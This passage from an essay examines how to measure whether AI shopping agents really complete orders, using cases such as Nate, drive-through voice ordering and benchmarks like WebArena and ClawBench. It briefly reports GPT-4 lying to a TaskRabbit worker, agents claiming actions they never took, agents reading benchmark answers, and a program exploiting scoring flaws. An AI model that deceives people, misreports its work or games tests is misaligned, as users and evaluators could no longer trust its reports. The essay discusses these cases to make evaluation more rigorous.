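Human labelling of training data is also a poor reason to deny that a machine did a task. WebGPT learned from human demonstrations, and every language model learns from text that people wrote. If past human work counted against autonomy, no language model could be autonomous. Saniger's defence of Nate also used this distinction between training a system and doing its task. According to Quinn Emanuel, after The Information reported on the company, he allegedly maintained that Nate used people only for labelling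 and training, for payment risks, and to complete purchases in certain "edge cases". Many companies could honestly describe their products this way, but prosecutors allege that people completed nearly all of Nate's orders.

### Counting the human work

Sometimes the model itself gets a person to help. OpenAI's 2023 system card for GPT-4, a report on the model's risks, describes a test in which GPT-4 got a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep bots out). GPT-4 falsely claimed to have a vision impairment. The researchers had suggested using TaskRabbit, and they operated the website for the model, which could not browse.

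A description of these cases should record, for each step of an attempt, who chose the action, who carried it out, who corrected it, and who was told about the human work. Phrases such as "fully automated" and "human in the loop" are too vague to convey this. The table gives these details for Nate and for Gemini's task mode, using Google's example of buying a USB-C charger.

| Question | Nate in early 2021, as alleged | Gemini's task mode in November 2026, as Google describes it |
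|---|---|---|
| Who chose the next action? | The user chose the product, and contract workers chose every step after that | Gemini, with the user's answers about wattage and colour |
| Who carried it out? | The workers, by typing the order into the shop's website | Google's software, though the user sometimes makes the final click |
| Who corrected it? | The workers | The user, who can object before Gemini buys |
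| Who was told? | The engineers who worked on automation, but not users, investors or most employees | The user, who takes part in each of these human steps |

For the dispute about language models, choosing the actions matters more than carrying them out. If a worker reads out "now click on the AAA pack" and a program moves the mouse, the worker has done the shopping. Having a person press the buttons while a model decides on every click would be clumsy, but it would still show that the model can choose the right actions. The researchers who operated TaskRabbit for GPT-4 carried out its steps and also did some of the choosing, since they gave it the idea of using the site.

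Corrections should be counted separately because correcting a small share of the steps can save many orders. Suppose an agent attempts 100 battery orders of ten steps each, and in 30 of them a hidden worker has to fix one step, such as replacing AA batteries with AAA. The worker has done 30 of the 1,000 steps, so the company can truthfully advertise that 97 percent of steps are automatic. But only 70 percent of the orders went through without help, which is the relevant figure for someone who wants to leave the job to the agent.

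The record should also show whether a person was watching, even if they changed nothing. If one of M's trainers read a conversation and let every message pass, the software may have done all of the work, but Facebook still had to pay for the trainer's time. Such an order is decent evidence of what the software can do, but weaker evidence that anyone would trust it unsupervised, which the sceptic on LessWrong doubted.

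The Gemini column relies on Google's own description, and Nate's investors also had a description from the company. An important difference is that in Google's account the buyer does the human work and can see it. But to rule out hidden help, an outsider needs the trajectory of every attempt, including the failed ones, labelled to show whether the model, a script or a person issued each command. According to prosecutors, Nate had some of this information in a dashboard of its automation rate, but Saniger restricted access to it and called the data a "trade secret".

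## Customers made to order through a chatbot

Nate's users couldn't see the people who completed their orders, but in other cases the customers do much of the work themselves. Suppose a shop replaces its search box with a chatbot. A buyer types that they need AAA batteries, turns down the AA pack the chatbot offers, picks a delivery date, and enters an address and card number on the usual checkout page. The shop can truthfully report that all its orders now go through AI, although the buyer made every decision and caught the chatbot's only error.

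The sceptic on LessWrong had already said in 2022 that this kind of success wouldn't count. That was reasonable, because if customers have no other way to order, heavy use shows little about the system.

### Containment and resolution

Companies whose customer service starts with a chatbot often measure its containment rate, the share of customer contacts that never reach a human employee, whether or not the customer got what they needed. The resolution rate is the share of contacts that end with the customer's problem solved, but a chatbot deserves credit only for the problems it solves without staff.

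Suppose 1,000 people contact a shop about batteries that have not arrived. Of these, 700 never reach an employee, and 250 of those give up. Containment is 70 percent, but the chatbot resolves at most 450 cases, or 45 percent. The resolution rate may be even lower, because some of the 450 may leave satisfied with a wrong answer, such as a false promise that the parcel will arrive tomorrow.

Containment can rise as the service gets worse. If each of the 250 customers who gave up tries once more and gives up again, the shop has 1,250 contacts, of which 950 never reached staff. Containment rises to 76 percent, but the chatbot has still solved at most 450 problems. A shop can also raise containment by hiding its phone number. Counting customers instead of contacts, and asking them a week later whether the batteries came, would avoid both problems.

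### Klarna's assistant

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, announced in February 2024 that an assistant built with OpenAI's technology had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month. The assistant handled two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats and, by the company's estimate, did the work of 700 full-time agents. Customers were about as satisfied with it as with human agents. They resolved their issues in under two minutes, down from 11, and repeat inquiries fell by 25 percent.

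Like a containment rate, the two-thirds figure measures who handled the chats, not how many problems were solved. The shorter time may be partly due to easier questions, if staff took the difficult ones. The fall in repeat inquiries is better evidence that the assistant solved problems, because people with an unsolved problem tend to come back, though some give up.

In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach one. It also kept the assistant, and said in November 2025 that it did work equivalent to that of 853 agents. The renewed hiring is therefore poor evidence that the assistant couldn't answer routine questions, but it does show that a company can publish good figures for a chatbot and later decide that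 its service has become worse.

### Coffee and pizza in ChatGPT

Starbucks launched a test version of an app inside ChatGPT on 15 April 2026, and the pizza chain Little Caesars followed a couple of days later. Unlike OpenAI's abandoned Instant Checkout, neither app took payment in the chat. Starbucks customers could describe a mood or upload a photo of their outfit to get a suggestion, then pay in the company's own app or on its website (Starbucks, 2026). Little Caesars also sends users to its own app or website to complete the order, according to QSRweb (2026).

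A reporter tried both for PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Finds Your Pizza but Loses the Checkout* but never got a pizza this way. A request for something low in fat and high in protein brought up recipes and other outside options. A second attempt produced one item from the menu, but no results came back after the reporter entered a ZIP code. The article opens by stating that getting a pizza took longer than driving to pick one up, but the failed order has no completion time to compare with the drive.

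The Starbucks app did better. It suggested a suitable drink, let the reporter choose a size in the chat and listed nearby shops. Once the reporter picked a shop, a browser opened and the ordinary Starbucks app handled login and payment.

In *ChatGPT's Tool for Ordering Starbucks Is So Staggeringly Bad*, Landymore describes videos in which one user got the same drink ready to order in just under 20 seconds with the Starbucks app and in about a minute and 40 seconds with ChatGPT. David Pierce of The Verge asked ChatGPT for a large iced coffee but still had to set the details by hand in a series of menus. ChatGPT then chose the wrong store, and Pierce ran out of free messages while trying to correct it. The weaker model that took over replied that it could not place the order.

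These trials were a few attempts at using a test version, so we can't estimate a failure rate from them. They also favour the ordinary app, which is quickest for people who already know what they want. Starbucks built the ChatGPT version for people who haven't decided, and nobody in these trials timed how long such customers take to order.

PYMNTS concluded that this was "not a technology failure", because payment details, loyalty points and order history are held in separate systems. That separation explains the second login, which Starbucks accepted to keep the sale inside its loyalty programme, but not the recipes or the wrong branch. Even when everything works, the customer chooses the drink and the shop, and pays. ChatGPT does roughly what it could already do for the battery order in December 2022, with the addition of a live menu and a basket.

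The division of work had changed little by the end of the year. According to PYMNTS's *Sweetgreen Lets AI Take the Order but Keeps the Checkout* (2026), customers of the salad chain Sweetgreen can build an order in ChatGPT or Claude, but they check out in Sweetgreen's app.

### Voice ordering at the drive-through

Unlike people who order inside ChatGPT, drivers who hear a synthetic voice at a restaurant's drive-through usually haven't chosen to use it. The number of orders such a system takes therefore depends mainly on how many restaurants install it.

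McDonald's tested voice ordering with IBM at more than 100 restaurants and ended the test in mid-2024, according to *McDonald’s just fired its drive-thru AI and is turning to humans instead* (Morris, 2024). The company cited "successes to date" but wanted to explore other suppliers. In June, ABC News' *McDonald's testing new AI ordering technology at some drive-thrus* (2026) reported that the company is testing a new system called ArchIQ. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the test involves five US restaurants and that Google is the partner. An account on X called McFranchisee claimed more than a million transactions, about 90 percent of them complete. Five restaurants each taking 1,000 orders a day this way would need 200 days to reach a million, so the claim implies either a long test or more restaurants.

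Taco Bell has deployed voice AI much more widely, at more than 890 drive-throughs in 38 states. PYMNTS's *Taco Bell Says AI Helps Workers Live Más, Quit Less* (2026) reports that the supplier, Omilia, sees early signs of lower staff turnover at these restaurants, with sales as good or better. Neither result shows how often the software gets an order right.

Checkers & Rally's, a burger chain, comes closer to that. Its system takes 1.1 million orders a month, and the number that need an employee's help has halved since January, according to PYMNTS's *Checkers & Rally’s AI Cuts Crew Handoffs in Half* (2026). But the halving alone doesn't show how much work is left for staff, since the share of orders needing help could have fallen from 40 percent to 20 or from 4 percent to 2.

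Independent figures come from Intouch Insight, a company that sends people to restaurants posing as ordinary customers. It made 120 visits to test voice AI for each of three reports: *Emerging Experiences* (2025), *Drive-Thru Study* (2025) and *2026 Drive-Thru Study* (2026).

| Share of the 120 visits | January 2025 | Summer 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI took the whole order | 74% | 72% | 64% |
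| AI took part, but not the whole order | 22% | 21% | 13% |
| Customer had to repeat something | 25% | 34% | Nearly 30% |
| Customer received the right order | 83% | 83% | 91% |

The drop to 64 percent is misleading because the 2026 figure includes 28 orders in which the AI took no part, even though the restaurants were reported to be using it. The AI finished 84 percent of the orders it did take part in, up from 77 percent in both earlier rounds, although that difference could be due to chance. The software may also not explain all of the rise in correct orders, because the 91 percent figure includes those 28 visits.

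In the summer 2025 results, the AI took the whole order in 72 percent of visits and got 81 percent of those orders right, so it completed a correct order alone in about 58 percent of visits. When an employee took over, 95 percent of orders were right. Employees make mistakes too. Across all the ordinary visits in that study, customers received the right order 87 percent of the time, only six points more than when the AI took the whole order.

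A low rate of employee intervention does not necessarily mean that an ordering system works well. In January 2025, employees stepped in on 3 percent of visits at Bojangles, 30 percent at Taco Bell and 33 percent at Wendy's. Bojangles customers received the right order 78 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent at Taco Bell. The Next Web's *Taco Bell’s voice AI expansion* treats the 3 percent as a sign of the Bojangles system's maturity, but Taco Bell's staff may have been catching errors that nobody at Bojangles noticed. The difference in accuracy could also be chance, since each chain had only 40 visits, with 31 correct orders at Bojangles and 37 at Taco Bell.

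Even the basic completion rate is uncertain. PYMNTS cites a 2026 report by QSR Magazine, a restaurant trade publication, in which AI at Burger King, Taco Bell and Wendy's completed 40 percent of orders without an employee. Intouch Insight visited the same three chains that summer and found a rate of 64 percent, or 84 percent when counting only orders in which the AI took part. These figures differ too much to all measure the same thing, so a completion rate is hard to interpret without its definition.

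### What customers' use can show

In a survey by the research firm Metrigy, about 80 percent of consumers preferred human order takers and only about 22 percent preferred AI agents, according to Hong (2026), in *Fast-food execs keep pushing for more AI systems*. Businesses assumed that roughly 40 percent preferred AI agents. Chick-fil-A, a large chain, also prefers human order takers and will keep them at its drive-throughs, according to Betz (2026), in *Chick-fil-A rules out AI drive-thru ordering*.

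Such preferences are evidence of what people like, which can differ from what works. In summer 2025, 97 percent of Intouch Insight's shoppers at restaurants with voice AI were satisfied, compared with 91 percent in the main study, even though the voice AI shoppers received the wrong order more often. Intouch Insight suggests that speed and novelty explain the higher satisfaction. Some satisfied customers may also not have noticed an error yet. One shopper in 2026 wanted chili as the side dish in a combo meal, got fries by default, and paid extra for the chili.

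Use is much better evidence when customers have a real choice and keep coming back. If someone can order in 20 seconds with the Starbucks app but still opens ChatGPT for the tenth time, they are presumably getting something from it. Restaurant Business' *ChatGPT will (almost) feed you now* argues that few people are likely to do this, since most large chains already make ordering easy. It suggests that ChatGPT is more useful to people who haven't decided where to eat, though Little Caesars expects people to use its app when planning how much food to buy for a party. The share of customers who return after the first month would help settle whether many people find ordering this way useful. Few of the people who tried voice shopping with Alexa came back to it.

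Shorter ordering times and fewer corrections are also evidence that a chatbot has improved, even if customers had no choice but to use it. If people used to correct 20 of every 100 battery orders and now correct 5, and no more wrong parcels arrive than before, the software interprets their orders better. This doesn't show that the chatbot could do the whole task alone, since a calculator also saves time and prevents errors but still needs someone to operate it.

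### A fair before-and-after comparison

The choice of baseline can reverse a result. In January 2025, visits to Taco Bell restaurants with voice AI took 5 minutes 15 seconds on average. Intouch Insight counted this as faster than its benchmark of 5 minutes 29 seconds, the average for ten chains the previous summer. But Taco Bell's own average that summer was 4 minutes 15 seconds, so its AI restaurants were a minute slower than the chain had been. The AI restaurants also had longer queues, which may explain some of the difference. In 2026, Intouch Insight compared visits with and without AI at the same three chains, and the times were almost the same, at 5 minutes 14 seconds with AI and 5 minutes 15 seconds without.

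A better test would switch the chatbot on and off in alternate weeks at the same shops, so that queues, menus and staff were similar with and without it. It would count everyone who tried to order, and measure at least the following.

| Measure | What a count of chatbot orders leaves out |
|---|---|
| Correct orders per 100 people who tried | People who gave up or received the wrong item |
| Customer's time from request to confirmation | Setting up the app, repeating the order and logging in again |
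| Corrections by the customer and by staff | Errors that somebody fixed before payment |
| Staff time per correct order | Employees listening in or taking over |
| Returns and repeat contacts over the next two weeks | Problems that only looked solved |

The two measures of time should be reported together, because a chatbot can move work from employees to customers without reducing it. Suppose each of 1,000 phone orders for batteries takes one minute of staff time and three minutes of the customer's time. With a chatbot, each order takes 0.3 minutes of staff time and 4.5 minutes of the customer's. The shop can report that it cut staff time by 700 minutes, or 70 percent, but its customers spend 1,500 minutes more.

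## How a test can verify that a task was completed

The number of orders counted as correct depends on how an evaluator checks them. The evidence can be, roughly from weakest to strongest, the agent's own report, its clicks, screenshots, the records of a simulated shop, or a receipt and a parcel from a real one. Even with the strongest evidence, evaluators accept some bad results and reject some good ones.

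| Evidence | What passes wrongly | What fails wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's report | The agent writes that the batteries are on their way, but the shop declined the card | The agent orders the right pack but runs out of steps before it can report this |
| A match with recorded clicks | The agent repeats the recorded clicks after the listings have moved, and buys AA batteries | The agent finds the right pack through a menu, but the person in the recording used the search box |
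| A model judge reading screenshots | The judge overlooks a line of small print about monthly delivery | The judge misses the screenshot that shows delivery on Thursday |
| A program checking a sandbox's final state | The right pack is in the order, but the agent also changed the buyer's saved address, which the program ignores | The agent buys a suitable pack that the program's author didn't list |
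| A receipt or delivery from a real shop | A hidden worker placed the order | The agent orders correctly, but the courier loses the parcel |

### Reports and recorded clicks

Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde's imitation shop logs every command an agent gives. This lets them detect what they call "phantom actions", which the agent says it has done but which match no command in the log. Someone who saw only the conversation would have to guess whether the agent had done what it said.

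An agent's private notes are no more reliable than its messages. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, 2026), agents sometimes noted that a task was nearly complete when they had missed a click or left a form unsaved. The human reviewers therefore trusted a site's own records most, followed by screenshots, the results of individual actions, the agent's answer, and finally its notes.

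An agent's recorded clicks show what it did, and a test can compare them with the route a person took to complete the same task. Mind2Web, a collection of web tasks from 2023, includes such a route for each task. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) object in *WebArena* that this comparison doesn't account for other valid routes or check whether the task was completed. Recorded routes also go out of date. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, examined 650 Mind2Web tasks and found that 47 percent were no longer valid or had an outdated route.

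### Screenshots and Online-Mind2Web

A model judge is a language model that decides whether another model's attempt succeeded. It can accept any sequence of steps that reaches the right result, and it works on live sites, where an evaluator can't check the shop's database. WebVoyager, a test on 15 live sites, used such a judge. Developers reported success rates close to 90 percent on it for two agents, OpenAI's Operator and Browser Use.

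Xue and colleagues found that these scores were inflated. Many tasks were so easy that a simple program solved 51 of a sample of 100 by running a Google search and opening one of the results. The judge also read the agent's closing message and often accepted false claims in it as true.

A judge that passes failed attempts inflates the scores of weak agents most, because they fail more often. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues found in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) that WebVoyager's judge passed at least 45 percent of failed attempts. If a judge passes 45 percent of failures and every success, an agent that completes 30 of 100 orders scores about 62 percent (30 + 0.45 × 70).

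Xue and colleagues built a replacement, Online-Mind2Web, with 300 tasks on 136 live sites. They rated each task's difficulty by the number of steps a person needs, and the ten-command battery order would count as medium. At least two people scored each attempt, and a third settled disagreements. Operator completed 61.3 percent of the tasks and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 completed 56.3 percent. The other four agents, including Browser Use, completed about 30 percent. The drop from 90 percent reflects harder tasks as well as the old judge's leniency, since the search program solved only 22 percent of a sample from the new test.

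The researchers also built a new judge, WebJudge. It lists the task's requirements, picks out the relevant screenshots, and uses these and the record of actions to decide whether the agent completed the task. It ignores the agent's closing message. With OpenAI's o4-mini as the underlying model, WebJudge agreed with people on 85.7 percent of attempts on average. For comparison, Rosset and colleagues cite an agreement rate of 89.3 percent between human experts on a similar collection of attempts.

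A judge can get the average nearly right and still be wrong about many individual attempts. WebJudge's success rate for Operator was 58.3 percent, three points below the human figure, but its verdicts differed from human ones on 16.3 percent of attempts. That works out to about 20 failed attempts marked as successful and about 29 successful ones marked as failed, so most of the errors cancelled out in the average. This is tolerable for ranking agents, but not for confirming that a particular buyer got the right batteries.

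Newer judges make fewer errors. Rosset and colleagues report that theirs passes 1 to 8 percent of failed attempts, compared with at least 22 percent for WebJudge. It selects the most relevant screenshots for each requirement separately, then checks again for things the buyer didn't request, such as a warranty added to a purchase. They refined it over 32 experiments by comparing it with human labels, so it may do worse on unfamiliar tasks. A judge can also be allowed to use evidence beyond the screenshots and to give no verdict on some attempts. On a test of phone tasks, the system in *VeriCUA* (2026) inspected the apps before writing its checks. It gave a verdict on 82 percent of attempts, and 95.1 percent of those verdicts were correct.

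### WebArena's state checks

Zhou and colleagues avoided most of these judgements by building the websites themselves. Their test, WebArena, released in July 2023, contains a working imitation shop, a discussion forum, a site for software projects and a system for managing an online store. Because the researchers run the sites, a program can check the database or the relevant page for changes after each attempt. If the task is to place an order, the program checks whether the order exists.

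For the batteries, such a program could find the newest order in the buyer's account, then check that the item is an AAA pack, the quantity is one, the total is below $15 and delivery is due by Friday. The result doesn't depend on which buttons the agent clicked or what it says afterwards.

The test has 812 tasks, made from 241 templates. In the first results, the best agent used GPT-4 and completed 14.41 percent of them. Five computer science students completed 78.24 percent of a sample of 170 tasks, taking an average of 110 seconds per task. About half of the students' failures came from misreading the request or leaving an answer or action incomplete, so 100 percent is the wrong standard for an agent.

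GPT-4's score also depended on one line in its instructions. WebArena includes some impossible tasks, and the researchers at first told the model to stop if a task seemed impossible. GPT-4 then gave up on 54.9 percent of the possible tasks, and its overall success rate was 11.70 percent. Removing the line raised that rate to 14.41 percent, although the model identified fewer of the impossible tasks.

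A state check can give the wrong result if its rules are too loose or too strict. One WebArena rule accepts any text that contains the expected words. Under a rule like that, a test for AA batteries would accept an AAA pack, because "AAA" contains "AA". Other rules reject attempts that met the request. Gan and colleagues reviewed the failures of GPT-5.5, a 2026 OpenAI model, on a 165-task version of WebArena. With the model in its best configuration, the checking program had accepted 51 attempts. The reviewers found 12 more that met the request, which raised the success rate from 30.9 to 38.2 percent. They did not review the attempts that had passed, so their corrections could only raise the score.

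Xue and colleagues reproduce figures from an earlier study that compared human judgments with WebArena's official rules. On a sample of WebArena tasks, people judged 55.1 percent of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's attempts successful, while 30.8 percent passed under the rules. However, across all the agents in that study, people rejected about a fifth of the attempts that had passed under the rules.

A program can also miss damage that its author didn't think to check for. An agent might order the right pack but also empty a wish list. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, recommend checking parts of the site that should stay the same as well as those that should change. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) describes how to look for such gaps by adding a wrong action to a correct run and seeing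 whether the program still passes it.

The sandbox must be reset before each attempt, or an order left over from an earlier attempt could make a later one look successful. *Routing Is Least Learnable Where It Is Most Valuable* (2026) reports six attempts that counted as successes only because earlier attempts had left changes on the sites.

### Receipts and parcels

A real order is the strongest evidence that an agent's actions had an effect in the real world. The shop issues the confirmation independently of the agent, the card statement shows the price, and anyone can open the parcel to check its contents. A receipt alone is weaker evidence, because it may not show that the agent started a subscription or that the shop later cancelled the order.

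As with Nate, the parcel can't show who placed the order, so the evaluator also needs a log of the attempt. Real purchases cost money and are hard to repeat under the same conditions, so one live test, ClawBench, intercepts the final request before it reaches the shop.

### Audits of the tests

Zhu and colleagues based their checklist for agent tests on two requirements. An agent should be able to pass a task only if it has the ability being tested, and a pass should mean that it completed the task. They applied the checklist to ten widely used tests. Seven failed to meet the first requirement, seven failed to meet the second, and all ten had gaps in how they reported results.

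In 38 percent of τ-bench's airline tasks, the customer wants something the airline's rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, so the correct outcome is an unchanged database. An agent that does nothing passes these tasks and scores 38 percent, more than GPT-4o's original score of 35.2 percent.

An agent that does nothing would also pass a shopping test that asked for a pack of AAA batteries under $15 when none was that cheap, if the program checked only that the agent had bought nothing. To pass, an agent should also have to tell the buyer why it didn't place the order. The test's designers could pair each impossible order with a possible one, and publish the score of an agent that does nothing next to the other agents' scores.

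On the same airline tasks, agents could also fail despite doing the right thing. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, read the logs of 13 models and found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the official answer contradicted the airline's policy. Eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had faults in the database or the scoring. With these tasks excluded, average pass^5 (success in all of five attempts) rose from 20.8 to 40.0 percent. The researchers looked for errors partly by searching for tasks that nearly every agent failed, so some of the rise may come from removing hard tasks, although they checked each one by hand.

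Logs can also show differences between models that their scores don't. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to break the airline's policy when a customer pressed it for a refund or an upgrade.

A test is meant to predict whether an agent will get the next order right. Picking the right batteries by luck is poor evidence of that, though a buyer may reasonably care only about the result. Reading logs can also lead to errors, because evaluators usually leave most of the work to language models, which make mistakes too. Kirgis and colleagues respond that looking for one kind of behaviour in a finished log is easier than carrying out the task, and they recommend checking a sample of the model's labels by hand.

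*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) audited 150 attempts that five tests had scored as failures, and found that 23 of these verdicts were wrong. In 16 cases, the agent had met the request but the checker rejected it. In the other seven, the task itself was broken. The error rate ranged from none of 24 verdicts on WorkArena to 5 of 23 on WebArena. Because the sample contained only attempts scored as failures, the audit doesn't measure how often the tests pass attempts they should fail.

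Newer tests still have unreliable checks. *Veritas* (2026) audited the official checking programs for 82 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a test of specialist computer work, and found that 27 of these programs accepted a wrong result or rejected a correct one.

People who correct a test have a conflict of interest if they also want a high score on it. *Surfer 2* (2025), which introduces a new agent, lists changes the agent's developers made to WebArena, including corrected prices and quantities. These corrections may all be right, but an outside group should make them, and the developer should also report the score from before the changes. WebArena-Verified, a later release with audited answers, partly meets this need because it keeps a record of each version, according to *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026).

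### Realistic sites and repeatable ones

Live sites are realistic, but they change. Two agents looking for batteries on different days may see different prices, and a shop testing a new design may show them different pages on the same day. A checking program can also stop working when a site changes. In OSWorld, a test of desktop tasks, changes to websites had broken 13 of the 46 browser tasks, and Zhu and colleagues calculate that this lowered one agent's score on the browser tasks by 28 percentage points.

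Sandboxed sites don't change between tests, but they can be easier to use than real ones. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) built ten imitation sites for *StressWeb* and then made them harder to use. GPT-5.2 passed 55.5 percent of the checkpoints on the clean sites, 39.8 percent when pop-ups interrupted it, and 23.4 percent when some buttons needed a double click, with no notice of this on the page. The human testers passed every checkpoint in all conditions. The researchers chose how severe to make these disturbances, so the drops don't predict how much worse an agent would do in a real online shop.

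One compromise is to test agents on close copies of real shops. Savadikar and colleagues, some of them at Shopify, compared agents on live shops and on copies of those shops, and found similar success rates and kinds of failure. If that holds more widely, a sandbox can replace live shops for testing ordinary browsing, but not for testing whether a shop will block an agent.

Another weakness of an unchanging sandbox is that a script can pass its tests by repeating recorded clicks, without ever looking at the screen. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues, 2026) describes such a script, which repeats the clicks from an earlier successful attempt by a leading model. On OSWorld, the script scored 71.1 percent and the model scored 70.6 percent. On the researchers' own test, which varies the data, appearance and starting screen, the script scored 6.9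 percent and the model scored 45.7 percent.

If a model completes a task with probability p, the chance that at least one of k recorded attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which is pass@k. On a site that never changes, the script can then repeat the successful attempt indefinitely. If p is 30 percent, five recordings give the script an 83 percent chance of completing the task. In a real shop, the same clicks could select a different product once the listings changed.

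The script is an extreme case of contamination, in which a model's score reflects having seen the tasks or answers in training or found them during the attempt. Kirgis and colleagues cite web agents that opened the test's data on a public website. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that a program built to exploit flaws in scoring got 100 percent on six tests of agents without solving a single task. Using new tasks and varied sites helps against memorised answers, and keeping the agent away from the scoring software helps stop it from exploiting such flaws.

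A score also depends on the harness as well as the model. In the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) results for Online-Mind2Web, Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded in 40.0 percent of tasks with the Browser Use harness and 36.7 percent with SeeAct. The full run cost $1,577 with Browser Use and $246 with SeeAct. Each completed task therefore cost about $13 with Browser Use, more than the price of an $11 order of batteries, and just over $2 with SeeAct.

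### Why blocked attempts stay in the count

Online-Mind2Web leaves out sites with strong protection against bots, and WebArena's imitation sites have no such protection. Both benchmarks therefore measure how often agents succeed on sites that don't block them, rather than how often buyers get their orders.

Leaving out blocked attempts can also reverse a ranking. Suppose two agents each try 50 easy shops and 50 difficult ones. Agent A completes 45 orders at the easy shops, but all the difficult ones block it. Agent B is never blocked and completes 45 easy orders and 25 difficult ones. If blocked attempts are left out, A scores 90 percent and B scores 70 percent, but counting them as failures lowers A's score to 45 percent and leaves B's unchanged.

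Dong and colleagues, by contrast, count a task as broken if a CAPTCHA stops the agent, and treat the recorded failure as a wrong verdict. That is fair to the model, but the buyer still doesn't get the batteries. Rosset and colleagues give two separate scores, one for how well the agent worked and one for whether the user got the result. An agent that finds the right product but then meets a login wall can do well on the first score and still fail the second.

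Developers who can discard blocked attempts have to decide afterwards which attempts were blocked, and they may be tempted to count an awkward failure as one of them. If they publish every attempt and the reason it ended, readers can calculate the success rate both with and without the blocked attempts.

### A convincing demonstration

Suppose a company says its agent can handle small household orders. An outside group could write 60 such orders, including the battery order and a few that no shop can fulfil, and give the list to a third party before the company sees it. The group would choose the shops at random from a public list of retailers, so the company couldn't pick the ones where its agent works best.

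The agent would attempt each order five times over several weeks, using the same model and harness. A log would record every command and every human action, including who chose or corrected each one. Someone outside the company would check each order against the shop's records and open the parcel. People given the same instructions, shops and time limit would provide a baseline, and the results would include the cost and time of every attempt, including failures. At $14.48 each, 300 battery orders would cost about $4,300 before returns, which is little for a company that sells agents.

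Making five attempts at each of 60 orders gives a less precise estimate of an agent's success rate than attempting 300 different orders, because an agent that fails an order once is likely to fail it again. D'Oro and colleagues warn that ignoring this makes results look more certain than they are. With m attempts per order and a correlation of ρ between attempts at the same order, the effective number of attempts is the actual number divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. If ρ is 0.5, the 300 attempts are equivalent to about 100 independent ones. For a success rate of 80 percent, the margin of error then grows from 4.5 to about 8 percentage points. Adding new orders would reduce the margin more than repeating old ones, but some repetition is necessary to measure whether the agent succeeds every time.

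The main kinds of test each meet some of these conditions.

| Condition | Sandbox with state checks, such as WebArena | Live sites with judged screenshots, such as Online-Mind2Web | A company's own demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks fixed beforehand | Yes | Yes, with replacements when sites change | Seldom |
| Sites not chosen by the developer | Yes, but they are imitations | Yes, but without heavily protected sites | No |
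| Every human action logged | Yes, if an outsider runs the agent | Yes, if an outsider runs the agent | Seldom |
| Repeated runs | Easy, because the sites reset | Possible, but the sites change between runs | Seldom published |
| Independent confirmation | A program reads the site's records | People or a model read screenshots | Sometimes a real order, usually on the company's word |
| Human baseline | Yes, on a sample of tasks | The number of steps a person needs, but no success rate | Seldom |
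| Cost and time | Easy to record | Easy to record | Seldom published in full |

Testers can run an agent hundreds of times in a sandbox, cheaply and under the same conditions, then have it place a smaller number of real orders to see whether it succeeds as often. If it completes 90 percent of its orders in the sandbox and 60 percent in real shops, the logs should show how much of the gap comes from refusals, pop-ups or wrong products.

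## Results on working websites

*ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer than most tests to showing whether agents can place orders in real shops. It tested eight models on 153 everyday tasks, such as buying goods, booking appointments and applying for jobs, across 144 live sites. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, completing a third of the tasks. On some other tests in 2026, agents completed more than 70 percent of tasks.

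### Stopping an order at the last moment

The ClawBench tasks came from people who named websites they used and things they did there. The researchers dropped tasks that required a code sent to a phone, an identity check, a paid subscription or a payment they couldn't safely stop. A person then completed each remaining task, and an annotator identified the web request that made it final, such as the one a page sends when a customer clicks "Place order". When an agent triggers a matching request, software in the browser saves the request's contents and blocks it. All earlier requests reach the real site.

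The agent acts for Alex Green, an invented person in Toronto, whose address, CV and email login it can read. It also gets a fake credit card. It starts each task in a browser with no cookies or history, has 30 minutes, and is told not to ask for confirmation. For the battery order, it would have to find the pack, sign up if the shop required it, enter the address and card number, and try to pay. It could pass even though the payment would fail. An ordinary order would involve less typing, because a buyer's own browser usually has a login and a card saved.

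A model judge, also running on Sonnet 4.6, compares the agent's trajectory with the person's and passes or fails the attempt. The agent may take a different route if it reaches an equivalent result.

| Model | Tasks completed | Shopping tasks completed, out of 16 | Median time | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | 10 | 10 min | $7.51 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 26.1% | – | 10 min | $1.02 |
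| GLM-5 | 24.2% | 5 | 29 min | $0.64 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.0% | 3 | 12 min | $1.55 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.3% | 1 | 10 min | $1.68 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.8% | – | 16 min | $3.34 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.5% | 1 | 3 min | $1.91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 3.3% | 0 | 8 min | $0.11 |

People took a median of about four and a half minutes. The test has no human success rate for comparison because it includes only tasks that a person had completed.

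Sonnet 4.6 did much better at shopping than at the other tasks, but it completed 10 of only 16 shopping tasks, so the 95 percent confidence interval is wide, at roughly 35 to 85 percent. Sonnet 4.6 was also expensive, at $7.51 per attempt and about $23 per completed task, which is twice the price of the batteries. GLM-5 cost less than $3 per completed task. On 68 of the 153 tasks, every model failed.

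### Why the attempts failed

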